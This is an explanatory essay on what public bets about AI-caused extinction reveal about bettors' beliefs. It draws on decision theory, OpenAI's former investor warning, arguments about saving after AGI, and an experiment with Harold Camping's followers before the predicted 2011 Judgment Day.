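New goods make the comparison harder still. If a treatment that stopped aging went on sale in 2029 for $1,000, statisticians could follow its price from then on, but they would have no price for 2017, when nobody could buy it. A person with $1,000 would be much better off in 2029 than in 2017, even if all other prices had stayed the same. A price index that began tracking the treatment only after it went on sale would miss most of that gain.

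Yudkowsky and Caplan can switch to another index, which protects them against bad statistics, but after a change this large honest statisticians could still disagree about how much money would equal $200 in 2017. The risk of such disagreement is greatest for MixedNuts's hundred-year bet and much smaller for Grilo's.

### OpenAI's warning to its investors

One prominent warning about money after AGI came from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by a nonprofit, to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. The investors' paperwork began with a large purple notice, and they had to agree that the company's mission came before their returns (OpenAI, 2019).

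OpenAI later published a similar notice on its website. It called an investment in its for-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC, high-risk and suggested thinking of it as a donation because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, quoted the page's passage putting the mission ahead of profit, using a version dated June 28, 2023.

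Some press coverage overstated the warning. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* said that AGI "may make money obsolete", while OpenAI had said only that the role of money was hard to know. According to heise's *Investments are donations*, the warning was about this uncertainty, not about the company failing or making no profit. But in the same notice, OpenAI also warned investors that they might lose everything for more ordinary reasons, since the company could put its mission ahead of their returns.

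The warning doesn't seem to have deterred investors. It was still on the website in 2025, when the Japanese investment company SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, as NDTV reported. Even investors who expected money to lose its value after AGI could have hoped to sell their shares before then.

The warning is no longer on the page. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders have owned the same type of ordinary stock since the company reorganized on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also has the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That right is useful only if shares still have value around 2040. Even so, OpenAI may not have changed its mind about money, since the warning described a corporate structure that the company was replacing.

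### The case for saving more

Some economists think that AI will make savings more important. Schrager (2026) argued in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that not even AI can suspend the basic laws of economics. She considers herself an AI optimist and owns shares in an index fund, which she described as a bet on the American economy.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes a more detailed argument. Capital is everything productive other than labor, such as tools, factories and computers. Today capital needs workers. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns less and the workers become more valuable. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of national income.

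Robots that can do any job would remove this limit, because they would stay useful as they multiplied. In that case, Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the owners of capital. Without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when the change came and who saved the most. A family that spent its fortune could hardly ever recover, since it couldn't earn another by working.

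Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a large share of that future to start accumulating capital as early as possible. They say this advice is for people who care about their place in the distribution, not how much they can buy, and they accept that wages might be very high in absolute terms. So Musk could be right that a person without savings will live well, while Trammell and Patel are right that such a person will own almost nothing. Someone who wants only comfort can agree with Musk, but someone who wants influence, or money to give away on a large scale, has reason to save.

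Trammell and Patel's view affects a prepaid bet in two ways. First, they think returns on investment would probably be many times higher than 5% a year. At 30%, for example, $100 would grow to about $1,379 in ten years. Alice could invest Ben's $100, pay him his $200, and keep $1,179. She would gain from the bet without expecting doom or spending any of the advance, and Ben would have made far more by buying shares himself.

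The other is through Alice's own income. A boom that makes the bet attractive to an investor can make it terrible for someone who lives on wages, because cT in the formula is what Alice consumes, not what the world produces. If she owns no capital, loses her job during the boom and sees her consumption fall by half, repaying Ben becomes very painful, and she should accept an R of 2 only if she puts the chance of doom at 75% or more.

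A house might also be worse collateral in such a world than it is today. Trammell and Patel call a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to profiting from automation. Most of its value comes from an aging building or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less. A lender who accepted Alice's home as collateral could see it lose value while shares rose sharply.

Critics of the essay doubt that today's owners would keep their share. One reader argued that AIs would know far more than human investors about which new kinds of capital were valuable, so the human share would shrink to roughly zero. Another objected that wealth might not mean the same thing after such a change. If either reader is right, Ben's shares and Alice's promise would be worth little, even if everyone survived.

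Trammell and Patel also recommend taxing capital heavily to limit inequality, which would make private savings matter less. Their argument is strongest if machines replace nearly all labor, property rights survive, and governments redistribute little. Musk's advice works only if abundance reaches people who own nothing, and he doesn't explain who would guarantee that.

People thinking about their own savings face the same uncertainty. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 proposal thought it made sense to spend everything if a benevolent power was going to give everyone a pension, but to buy shares if copied human minds were going to take over paid work. In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong's users, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Neither of the first two people to reply favored saving less. One was being more careful with money than before because they expected strange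 times even if things went well.

### The feast-or-famine bet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. His bet with Caplan doesn't require him to predict which. It is about gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation.

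Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world product in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both amounts rise with the CPI. Neither man pays in advance, and the loser must pay and publicly concede within three months of the result becoming clear.

World product would have to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years. At 3% a year, it would reach only about 1.8 times its starting size. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost this bet in every earlier twenty-year period.

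The bet doesn't require AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war that halved production would count. It also doesn't depend on official figures, because Caplan has to count production they might leave out, such as things AI systems build in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky wins if it is merely plausible that world product reached either limit, but Caplan decides what is plausible. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated first, the monetary stake is cancelled and a substitute judge chosen by Caplan names the winner.

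Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so his betting quotient is one sixth, or about 17%. If a dollar were worth the same to him in every outcome, he should accept the bet when he thinks his chance of winning is higher than that. Neither side lends the other money, so we can infer much less about interest rates from his acceptance than from Yudkowsky's.

The changing value of money still affects him. Suppose his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his consumption, his consumption rises and falls with world product, and world product grows 1.8 times in an ordinary future. If he expects only a feast, he needs about a 31% chance of winning, because he would collect the $5,000 when he was already rich. If he expects only a famine, about 5% is enough, because the money would arrive when he badly needed it. An onlooker who doesn't know which extreme he expects can't tell much about how likely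 he thinks either one is.

Extinction remains a problem because Caplan couldn't pay Karnofsky, even though world product would fall to zero and Karnofsky would technically win. Suppose Karnofsky gave sudden extinction a 30% chance, an extreme economic boom or collapse that people survive 10%, and an ordinary future 60%. He would then have a 10% chance of collecting $5,000 and a 60% chance of losing $1,000, so he should refuse the bet even though he thinks an extreme outcome is 40% likely.

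He would do better if the disaster came slowly. If world product halved in 2035 and humanity died out in 2040, he could collect in between, provided both men survived the collapse and Caplan still had the money.

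## What the terms of a bet reveal about belief

Karnofsky's bet is hard to interpret without knowing which extreme he expects. Other bets raise the same difficulty, because onlookers can't turn a price into a probability unless they know what money would be worth to the bettor in each outcome.

### The assumption behind betting odds

In 1926, roughly a decade before de Finetti, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote about measuring belief by bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* restates de Finetti's definition as the price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. An onlooker learns less from a single accepted bet, because a woman who pays $30 for a promise of $100 if it rains might also have paid $60.

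*On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that Ramsey and de Finetti's result in effect treats money as an objective measure of value. A dollar must therefore be worth the same to the bettor whether or not it rains, and the thousandth dollar must be worth as much as the first. The second condition fails for large sums. De Finetti therefore suggested keeping the prizes small, but Ramsey had pointed out that people may not care about small sums. Yudkowsky's $100 is small enough that he could ignore the risk, but he could also have taken a bet of that size for fun.

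Ramsey had a cleverer method too. He began with what he called ethically neutral propositions, which the person doesn't care about for their own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. Her choices between gambles on the coin show how much she values various prizes. Ramsey could then use those values to measure her belief in something else, X. If she is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives her B if X is true and C if it isn't, her probability for X is

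(value of A − value of C) / (value of B − value of C).

The formula works only if B is worth as much to her when X is true as it was in the coin gambles. If X is human extinction, no prize meets that condition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mentions a man in the UK who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 11, 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Dividing his stake by a million would not show how likely he thought this was. The notes suggest that a bet measures at most a person's belief that an event will happen and that somebody will verify it. The need for verification makes no difference to a bet on rain on Saturday, but it matters for a bet on extinction, which nobody could verify.

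### A husband's bets on his wife's operation

Money can also lose its value to a bettor who survives. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives a person's probabilities and values from their choices. The letter appeared as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), in a volume edited by the economist Jacques Drèze.

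Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through Aumann's case. Mrs. Smith is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his honest opinion before she decides. She asks a decision theorist to learn it by offering her husband bets on the result.

If she lives, winning x dollars is worth x to him. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change this.

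| If his wife dies, Mr. Smith would | Value of winning x dollars then | His own estimate that she will die | Estimate an onlooker would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become more cautious | √x | 50% | Varies with the prize |
| Give up worldly things | −x | 33% | Lower than for an impossible event |
| Stop caring about anything | The same for every x | 50% | 0% |
| Enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | 50% | 33% |

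The cautious husband's choices are inconsistent. He is offered a choice of two bets. One pays if his wife dies. The other pays if the operation succeeds and a spinner with five equal sections lands on his number, which has a 10% chance of happening. For a $100 prize, he would choose the spinner bet, so he seems to think she has less than a 10% chance of dying. But for a $9 prize, he would bet on her death. The second husband doesn't want money if his wife dies, so he would choose a bet he can't win over one that pays on her death. Both husbands' choices break rules in Savage's theory, so the decision theorist would see that something was wrong.

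The last two husbands give no such warning. Their choices satisfy all of Savage's rules, and the method produces a definite but wrong answer. Mrs. Smith might agree to the operation because her husband's bets imply that he thinks her risk of dying is zero, when he actually thinks it is 50%.

Someone who bets on extinction without payment in advance is in the same position as the husband who would stop caring about anything. Baccelli distinguishes events that a person considers impossible from events in which they have no use for a prize, and shows that the two lead to identical choices. He concludes that, without further assumptions, we can safely infer only that a person who prefers more money to less in some outcome thinks that outcome is possible. By that standard, Caplan's $100 proves only that he thinks the world might survive and Yudkowsky might pay him.

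Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane discussed the problem in the last row in 1990. It also arises with currencies. A woman in Germany might think there is a 50% chance that the dollar will fall to half its present value in euros. If she bets on this in euros, her choices will imply 50%. If she bets in dollars, her choices will imply 33%, because any dollars she wins will buy only half as much. Each set of bets is consistent, and an onlooker who didn't know which currency she spends couldn't tell which percentage matches her belief.

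### Two people who accept the same odds

Suppose Alice is a farmer and Ben is a teacher, and someone offers each of them an even bet of $10 on a drought this summer. Alice thinks the chance is 25%, and Ben thinks it is 50%. Ben's salary doesn't depend on the weather, so the bet breaks even for him. Alice would lose most of her income in a drought, and an extra dollar would then be worth three times as much to her as in a normal year. If a dollar in a normal year counts as 1, her expected gain is

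0.25 × 3 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 × 10 = 0.

She breaks even too, although she thinks a drought is half as likely as Ben does. In general, let p be a bettor's probability for the event, and v the value of an extra dollar if it happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. The betting quotient q at which they break even satisfies

q / (1 − q) = v × p / (1 − p).

An onlooker can observe q but must also know v to work out p. Many people buy fire insurance for the same reason as Alice. They pay more than their expected loss because they would badly need the money after a fire, not because they overestimate the danger.

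A better method of asking doesn't solve the problem. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprint an analysis that Kadane wrote with the decision theorist Robert Winkler in the 1980s. It covers three ways of getting a probability out of an expert:

- A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and the expert says what it is worth.
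- A scoring rule pays the expert according to how well a stated probability fits the result.
- A lottery asks the expert to compare a prize that depends on the event with the same prize from a machine whose chance of paying is known.

The promissory note, the scoring rule and the lottery all recover the expert's true probability if each extra dollar is worth the same to the expert as the last. If it isn't, all three require that the expert have nothing else at stake in the event, which Kadane and colleagues call the no-stakes condition. That is enough for the lottery, because its two prizes are equally large and equally risky. The promissory note and the scoring rule also require the payments to be tiny.

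Alice fails the no-stakes condition. She would be indifferent between a prize in a drought and the same prize from a machine that pays half the time, so the lottery also gives a probability of 50% instead of 25%. An expert from another country who has no farm might satisfy the condition for a drought, but nobody can satisfy it for human extinction.

### Six unknowns behind one price

Payment in advance means that the doom side doesn't need to enjoy any money after doom. But it replaces a comparison between two outcomes with one between money today and money years from now, which brings in other unknowns. Behind a single accepted price there are at least six:

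- the probability of doom by the deadline, p
- impatience, which is now all that the yearly rate r covers
- the value of a dollar at the deadline if the world survives, compared with a dollar now, m
- the chance that the doom side will actually repay if the world survives, k
- the value of publicity, s, for each dollar of the advance
- access to credit

If the doom side's only alternative is to do nothing, and failing to repay costs them nothing else, they should accept when

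1 + s ≥ (1 − p) × k × m × R / (1 + r)^T.

The formula omits access to credit, which can override every other factor. Someone who can borrow more cheaply than through the bet, and who doesn't value the publicity, should refuse the bet at any value of p, because doom would cancel the loan too.

Each person in the table would just break even on the terms of the 2017 bet, with R at 2 and T at 13.

| Doom side | r | m | k | s | Probability of doom |
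|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, with no other motive | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Impatient | 3% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Expects to need money less | 0% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| Might not repay | 0% | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 29% |
| Enjoys the publicity | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| A little of everything | 2% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 17% |
| Expects to need money more, dislikes publicity | 0% | 1.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 73% |

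An ordinary person might be slightly impatient, slightly optimistic about their income, slightly unreliable and slightly pleased by attention. Together these traits lower the break-even probability from 50% to 17%. The terms of the bet give only one condition on the six quantities, so even someone who knew four of them exactly could not work out the other two.

The survival side's acceptance is just as hard to interpret. If Caplan would otherwise have spent his $100 today, with an r of 2% and no doubts about repayment, he should have accepted if he put the chance of doom anywhere below 35%. He called Yudkowsky's worry fanciful, but he could have accepted the same terms even if he had thought there was a one in three chance that everyone would die.

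A reader of Caplan's announcement, signing as blink, asked Caplan what present value he placed on the bet. Blink thought there were so many variables that it was hard to infer much about either man's beliefs or to separate them from his attitude to risk. Blink also considered Yudkowsky a special case because he clearly wanted to lose.

### Yudkowsky's joke

In a comment below the announcement, Yudkowsky explained how the bet came about. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, would not win its match against the champion Lee Sedol, and one that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan had again won all his bets, including one that Trump would not concede the election by a certain Saturday.

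Yudkowsky proposed betting Caplan that AI would destroy the world before 2030, in order to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" and his own tendency to lose. He stressed that, because of this motive, the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part, meaning a firm view about how likely the event was.

He then qualified this by saying that, when he joked to himself about what he could get out of Caplan's winning streak, his intuition was that the most he could reasonably ask was for the world to last until 2030. He accepted that people might draw conclusions from this. They probably should, since it suggests that he was seriously worried about the 2020s. But those conclusions would rest on his comment, which anyone could have made without betting.

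Kevin Dick, another reader, took the joke more seriously. He guessed that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that Caplan's betting ability really did affect events, which would make the bet very cheap insurance for humanity. In that case, Yudkowsky would have accepted the bet even if he thought doom unlikely. Blink doubted that Yudkowsky could give this idea much probability. Whether or not Yudkowsky half believed it, he had a reason for betting that was unrelated to whether $100 now was worth $200 later.

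A third reader, Silas Barta, mocked the idea that a trivial sum could prove someone's sincerity about the most important issues of the day. The advance comes to less than $8 per year of the bet. Yudkowsky could lose $200 without noticing, so the amount doesn't rule out that he bet as a joke, as a favor to a friend or for publicity.

### Colbourn's signal

Colbourn staked far more and said he was mainly sending a signal. He wanted to bet a significant amount because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet, and he thought another would have little effect. His opponent, Grilo, came from the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. Colbourn would have preferred to bet against an "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible and considers his fears nonsense. He thought that would send a stronger signal.

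One reader of Grilo's announcement thought it slightly bad to publicly accept bets that lose money on average and present them as judgments about the facts when the real aim is publicity for a cause. The reader had long worried about this in prediction markets, especially those with few traders. The reader considered the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which he conceded in 2023, a worse example, and credited Colbourn and Grilo with being unusually open. Another reader agreed that using bets as signals makes them less useful for finding out what people believe.

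Publicity can greatly lower the probability of doom at which a bettor breaks even. With an r of 5%, Colbourn broke even on Grilo's terms at about 40%, or at 22% if the publicity was worth €3,000 to him. An onlooker who doesn't know how much he valued the publicity can't tell which figure applies.

Even if Colbourn made the bet to send a signal, it still carries some information. He would hardly have promised €20,000 to draw attention to a danger he didn't believe in. The bet is good evidence that he is worried, but it isn't good evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is, because someone who gave it a 5% chance could also think a public warning was worth thousands of euros.

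Colbourn's purpose also makes it less clear which probability the bet measures. He hoped that the advance, as a gift to PauseAI, would make doom less likely. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, examines bettors who can influence the events they bet on, which decision theorists call moral hazard, and argues that this can be compatible with Savage's theory. An onlooker still has to decide whether to estimate Colbourn's probability of doom with the gift or without it, though a gift of €10,000 probably changes it very little.

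The survival side can have similar motives. Caplan is known for his bets, and one forum user suspected that he enjoys making them. He may have accepted a lower return because another bet adds to his reputation for betting.

### A record that can go only one way

Caplan will add two more wins to his betting record if the world still exists on January 1, 2030, but if it has ended, nobody will be left to record his losses. One commenter on Yudkowsky's bet imagined many parallel worlds, 55% of which end by 2030. In this scenario, Caplan gains prestige in the 45% that survive, while Yudkowsky doesn't gain any in either case.

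The number of bets a forecaster has won, a common measure of skill, is useless for bets on extinction. Suppose Ben bets on survival once a decade for fifty years. Anyone alive to look at his record at the end will find five wins out of five, whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 50% a decade. The record would also be the same whether he was a brilliant forecaster or bet on survival each time without thinking.

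Humanity has about a 95% chance of surviving the fifty years in the first case, compared with 3% in the second. Some people would take its survival as evidence that the danger was always small. Others would object that nobody could have observed anything else. Either way, the evidence is that people are still alive, which everyone can see without looking at Ben's record.

Caplan's wins on other subjects are better evidence of skill, since he could have lost those bets and people would have known. But a list of wins is hard to judge without the odds. Brandon, one of Caplan's readers, pointed out that he could bet ten Austrian economists $100 each that the dollar would not suffer hyperinflation by 2030. He might win $1,000, but he didn't think this would entitle him to boast. Ted Sanders suspected that Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets. Neither that skill nor skill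 at predicting other subjects would show that Caplan knows much about AI.

The doom side faces the same asymmetry. Another commenter described Yudkowsky's bet as a trade in which he gets more attention for the danger before 2030 and loses credibility afterward if people are still alive. The commenter compared it with the bet on metal prices that the biologist Paul Ehrlich famously lost to the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich would have won and embarrassed Simon if prices had risen, but Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan can never publicly vindicate him.

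Some of the other bets are a little fairer in this respect, because their conditions don't require extinction. Under the gift deed, if a disaster left fewer than a billion people alive, the survivors could see that Colbourn had been right. Yudkowsky could live to win his bet against MixedNuts if medicine put an end to old age, though this would hardly support his warnings about AI.

### What an onlooker can still infer

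An onlooker who can't find the exact probability can still look for a range, by stating limits for the other unknowns. Take Colbourn's bet with Grilo, and suppose that he could not have borrowed the money elsewhere. Let r be at most 5%, and let the publicity be worth at most a tenth of the advance. Assume also that he thought himself at least 90% likely to repay if the world survived, and that he expected a euro in 2028 to be worth between 80% and 100% of a euro in 2024. The lowest break-even probability under these assumptions is

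1 − (1.1 × 1.05^3.67) / (0.9 × 0.8 × 2) ≈ 0.09.

His acceptance would then show that he put the chance of doom by the end of 2027 at 9% or more. That lower limit is far below his own estimate of about 50%, but it would still separate him from Grilo, who thought extinction almost impossible. If r could be as high as 10%, his acceptance would set no lower limit. Such a range depends mostly on the assumptions behind it, so an onlooker who reports the range should report the assumptions too.

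Larger stakes reveal more about belief because the value of publicity and amusement doesn't grow in proportion to the money. Suppose someone values the attention from a public bet at $1,000, is perfectly patient and sure to repay, and will value a dollar as much later as they do now. If they are offered $100 now and must repay double if the world survives, they should accept even if they think doom is impossible. To accept a $10,000 advance on the same terms, they would need to think doom at least 45% likely, and for $250,000, almost 50%.

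That last figure is the most Colbourn said he would bet. The offer is some evidence of his belief, since someone could have accepted it, but the bets he is known to have made since then are far smaller. Very large stakes also bring back the problem de Finetti wanted to avoid by using small prizes, because a ruinous loss hurts out of proportion to its dollar amount.

A refusal can be informative if the terms are good enough. Suppose Ben offers Alice an advance and asks her to repay it in ten years with only 10% more, after inflation, if the world survives. Alice believes there is a 50% chance of doom by then, but she refuses. Even if she is perfectly patient and certain to repay, her refusal makes sense only if she expects a dollar to be worth at least 1.8 times as much to her later as it is now, or if the trouble of making the bet is at least as bad for her as losing 45% of the advance.

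If Alice turns down an advance of $100, it is easy to believe that the bet would be $45 worth of trouble to her. Kokotajlo invited people to send him money, which he promised to repay with interest in 2030, but decided against it a few sentences later because he expected the paperwork to be more trouble than the money was worth. Mark Bahner, who thought Caplan was taking easy money from Yudkowsky, said that he probably wouldn't make such a bet even after AI had killed its first million people, because it would be too depressing. Neither refusal reveals much about the person's beliefs. But if Alice turns down an advance of $100,000, $45,000 worth of trouble or gloom is a poor excuse, and an onlooker could reasonably doubt that she believes what she says.

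An onlooker could learn more by asking the same person for two prices. Suppose Alice expects the world to end on a particular day. For $100 now, she would promise to repay at most $120 if payment was due the week before that day, and at most $240 if it was due the week after. Her impatience, her income and her liking for publicity are almost the same for both payments, so they can't explain why the price doubled. If she would be equally likely to repay on either date as long as the world still existed, she must think there is about a 50% chance that she will never have to make the later payment. If she plans to spend everything before the end, her estimate may be lower, because she might be unable to pay afterward. Yudkowsky and Colbourn have never named a day on which they expect the world to end, but some religious groups have.

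## An experiment with people who expected doomsday on a fixed date

Harold Camping, the president of Family Radio, a Christian broadcasting network in California, had calculated from the Bible that Judgment Day would fall on May 21, 2011. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that offered some of his followers a choice between a little money before that date and possibly much more after it.

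### Why later money would be worthless to a believer

Camping taught that on May 21 God would take the saved up to heaven, an event called the Rapture. Everyone else would face enormous earthquakes and five months of suffering, until God destroyed the universe on October 21. Many followers weren't sure whether they would be among the saved, but money would be useless to them either way. Those in heaven would not need dollars, and those still on Earth would have little to buy and probably no bank to cash a check.

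Some had already arranged their finances around the date. KUNC's *Is the End Nigh?* (2011) describes a couple who had quit their jobs and moved to Orlando to hand out religious leaflets. They had a two-year-old daughter and a baby due in June, and had budgeted to have no money left on May 21.

### Five dollars today or more in four weeks

The researchers set up a table outside a Bible study that Camping led in Alameda, California, on May 8 and May 15. They paid each participant $5 in cash for answering a survey and gave Family Radio $3 for each completed survey. Participants could then earn more by choosing between a $5 check that day and a check for some other amount that they couldn't cash until four weeks later, in June.

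To find the smallest later amount that each person would accept, the researchers used a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. It had three steps:

1. The participant looked at a picture of 50 balls, each with an amount from $1 to $500 on it, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. Anyone who preferred the $5 to all of them circled a box saying so.
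2. A researcher tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. Half the packets, roughly, required one head, which gave a 50% chance. The others required four heads in a row, a chance of about 6%. The researchers assigned the packets at random.
3. If the coins came up heads, the researcher drew a ball from a bag. A participant who had circled that amount got a check for it, payable in four weeks. Otherwise the participant got a $5 check to use at once.

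A person's cutoff is the smallest amount they circled. Nobody could gain by misstating it, because the circles had no effect on which ball came out of the bag. Suppose Alice is willing to wait for $20 or more, but circles only amounts above $50, hoping for a better deal. If the $30 ball comes up, she gets $5 today, although she would rather have waited for the $30. If she instead circles every amount from $10 up and the $10 ball comes up, she has to wait for the $10, although she would rather have had $5 today.

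On May 14, members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco made the same choices. The denomination grew out of an American movement that expected the end of the world in the 1840s. Adventists still believe that Judgment Day is near, but reject attempts to date it. On average, these participants gave Judgment Day a 40% chance of coming within their lifetimes. Most had heard of Camping's prophecy, but very few believed it.

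### What the two groups chose

Twenty-seven people took part at the Bible study. Before analyzing the results, the researchers excluded a mother and daughter who had discussed the choice, and two observers who didn't belong to the group.

| | Family Radio followers | Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 23 | 29 |
| Median cutoff | $500 | $7 |
| Average cutoff | $487 | About $20 |

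Of the 23 followers, 22 had a cutoff of $500, the highest value the researchers recorded, which they also assigned to anyone who circled nothing. The other follower's cutoff was $200. Religioscope, reporting on a conference talk about the study, described this person as the one exception to the followers' willingness to give up larger later payments, although this person also preferred $5 today to any later payment below $200. Religioscope also reported that every follower claimed to be certain of the date, but according to the paper, the vast majority did.

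The study appeared four years later in the *Journal of Public Economics* as *The economics of faith*. In it, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) again conclude that the followers' beliefs were extreme and sincere. As far as the researchers know, nobody had measured religious beliefs with real money before.

### How much belief a refusal of $500 implies

Suppose a follower gives the prophecy probability p. If we ignore impatience and distrust of the researchers, a promise of $500 after the date is worth (1 − p) × $500 to the follower today. A follower who prefers $5 today values the promise at no more than $5, so p is at least 99%.

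The Adventists' choices help to allow for impatience and distrust. Their median cutoff was $7, so a typical Adventist valued a dollar in four weeks at 5/7 of a dollar today, or about 71 cents. If the followers were otherwise like them, the calculation becomes

p ≥ 1 − 7/500 = 98.6%.

This is the earlier break-even formula with a repayment multiple of 100 and (1 + r)^T = 1.4. The table shows the cutoffs for other levels of belief.

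| Belief that the world will end first | Cutoff with no impatience | Cutoff with a typical Adventist's impatience |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 | $7 |
| 50% | $10 | $14 |
| 80% | $25 | $35 |
| 90% | $50 | $70 |
| 99% | $500 | $700 |

Because the amounts stopped at $500, the experiment couldn't distinguish a follower who was 99% sure from one who had no doubt. The researchers wondered whether true believers would have passed up $5,000 or even $5 million, but the rules on research with human subjects barred sums large enough to seem coercive.

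The 98.6% may be too low for people who had spent heavily before the date. If the couple in Orlando were wrong, they would have no savings and a baby on the way on May 22, and $500 would be worth far more to them then than in early May. For a person who would value a dollar twice as much in June as in early May, refusing $500 implies a belief of at least 99.3%. Augenblick and colleagues prove that their calculation understates belief for anyone who has more than $500 to spend and gets less satisfaction from each extra dollar than from the last.

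### Other reasons to refuse the money

The comparison with the Adventists makes several mundane explanations unlikely. If the instructions had been too confusing, or if churchgoers in general doubted that strangers would honor a check, the Adventists should have refused the later money too.

Their $7 cutoff looks strangely high, since a return of 40% every four weeks would turn $5 into almost $400 in a year. Part of the reason is probably the nuisance of keeping a check for a month. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2020) explains that such choices depend partly on things other than how people feel about waiting. This doesn't invalidate the calculation, which needs only the combined effect of all these things and the assumption that it was the same in both groups.

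That assumption could be wrong if Camping's followers trusted the researchers less than the Adventists did. But for distrust alone to explain the result, it would have to be extreme: a follower who didn't expect the world to end on May 21 would have had to think the $500 check had only about a 1% chance of being good, while accepting a $5 check from the same people. The researchers could have tested for distrust by also offering the followers a check payable on May 20.

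A more troubling possibility is that circling $500 felt like a betrayal of the faith. A follower with serious doubts might have refused the later money out of loyalty, even though nobody else in the group could see the answer. Someone who circled every amount above $5 could expect $79 if the researcher drew a ball. To a follower who gave the prophecy a 50% chance, that was worth about $40, or $35 more than the immediate check. After allowing for the coin tosses, refusing the later money cost such a follower about $2 if the choice depended on four coins and $17 if it depended on one.

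Many people would give up $2 to avoid feeling disloyal, but fewer would give up $17. The followers' choices looked the same in both conditions. This is some evidence, though not strong, that they weren't just making a cheap gesture of loyalty. With 23 people in two groups, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

The small sample matters more for estimating how common such certainty was among Camping's followers than for the main comparison, where the gap between $7 and $500 is so wide. Even if the 23 had been a random sample, a result of 22 out of 23 would be compatible with a true share as low as 78%.

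The participants weren't a random sample. About 100 adults attended the Bible study, and about half of those who read the consent form declined to continue. Some people in both groups thought the study resembled gambling, or work that they shouldn't do on the Sabbath. The researchers had at first put the balls in a bingo cage, which made the study look more like gambling. They suspect that these objections kept out some of the strictest believers. But people who went to hear Camping in person were probably more committed than the average listener to his radio network.

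### Faith as a "demand for beliefs"

Augenblick and colleagues also wanted to explain why anyone would hold such a belief. In their model, each person starts with some probability that life will go on as usual and can either keep it or adopt complete faith in the Rapture. Only complete faith earns a reward in heaven if the Rapture comes. But people have to act on the belief they choose, so a full believer saves nothing and is left poor if the date passes. The reasoning comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God was a good wager because the possible reward was so great.

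Suppose a woman has $100 to divide between the time before and after the date, and her satisfaction in each period is the square root of what she spends. If she starts out giving the Rapture a 50% chance, she should choose complete faith as long as heaven is worth at least a quarter as much to her as spending the whole $100 at once. If she starts out at 1%, heaven has to be worth about 41 times as much as spending the $100. In the model, nobody ends up with a belief between their starting point and total certainty. The survey answers fit this fairly well, since very few people in either group gave the prophecy an intermediate probability.

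If people choose beliefs in this way, fewer should choose them when they cost more. Testing this was the main purpose of the coin tosses. For a person who would otherwise have waited for any sum above $5, acting as a full believer cost about $4.60 with four coins and $37 with one. The higher cost made no visible difference. The researchers suggest that people may need longer to adjust, or that these followers were too committed for such sums to matter. The second suggestion is very plausible, because someone who expects eternal life in return for complete faith would hardly give up that faith for $37.

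But the followers would have behaved the same way if they had never chosen their belief and had simply found Camping's arithmetic convincing. The researchers argue that the belief was a choice because the Adventists had a similar theology, and mostly knew of the prophecy, yet didn't accept it. But people can draw different conclusions from the same Bible because they trust different teachers. The experiment is much better evidence that the followers were sincere than of how they came to believe.

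### Why the same method fails for a long bet

A 40% allowance for the four-week wait lowered the belief implied by the experiment only from 99% to 98.6%, because the largest later payment was 100 times the immediate one. In the 2017 bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, the repayment is only twice the advance, so modest impatience over thirteen years could explain Yudkowsky's acceptance. A person's income, health and plans can also change a great deal in thirteen years, but usually not in four weeks.

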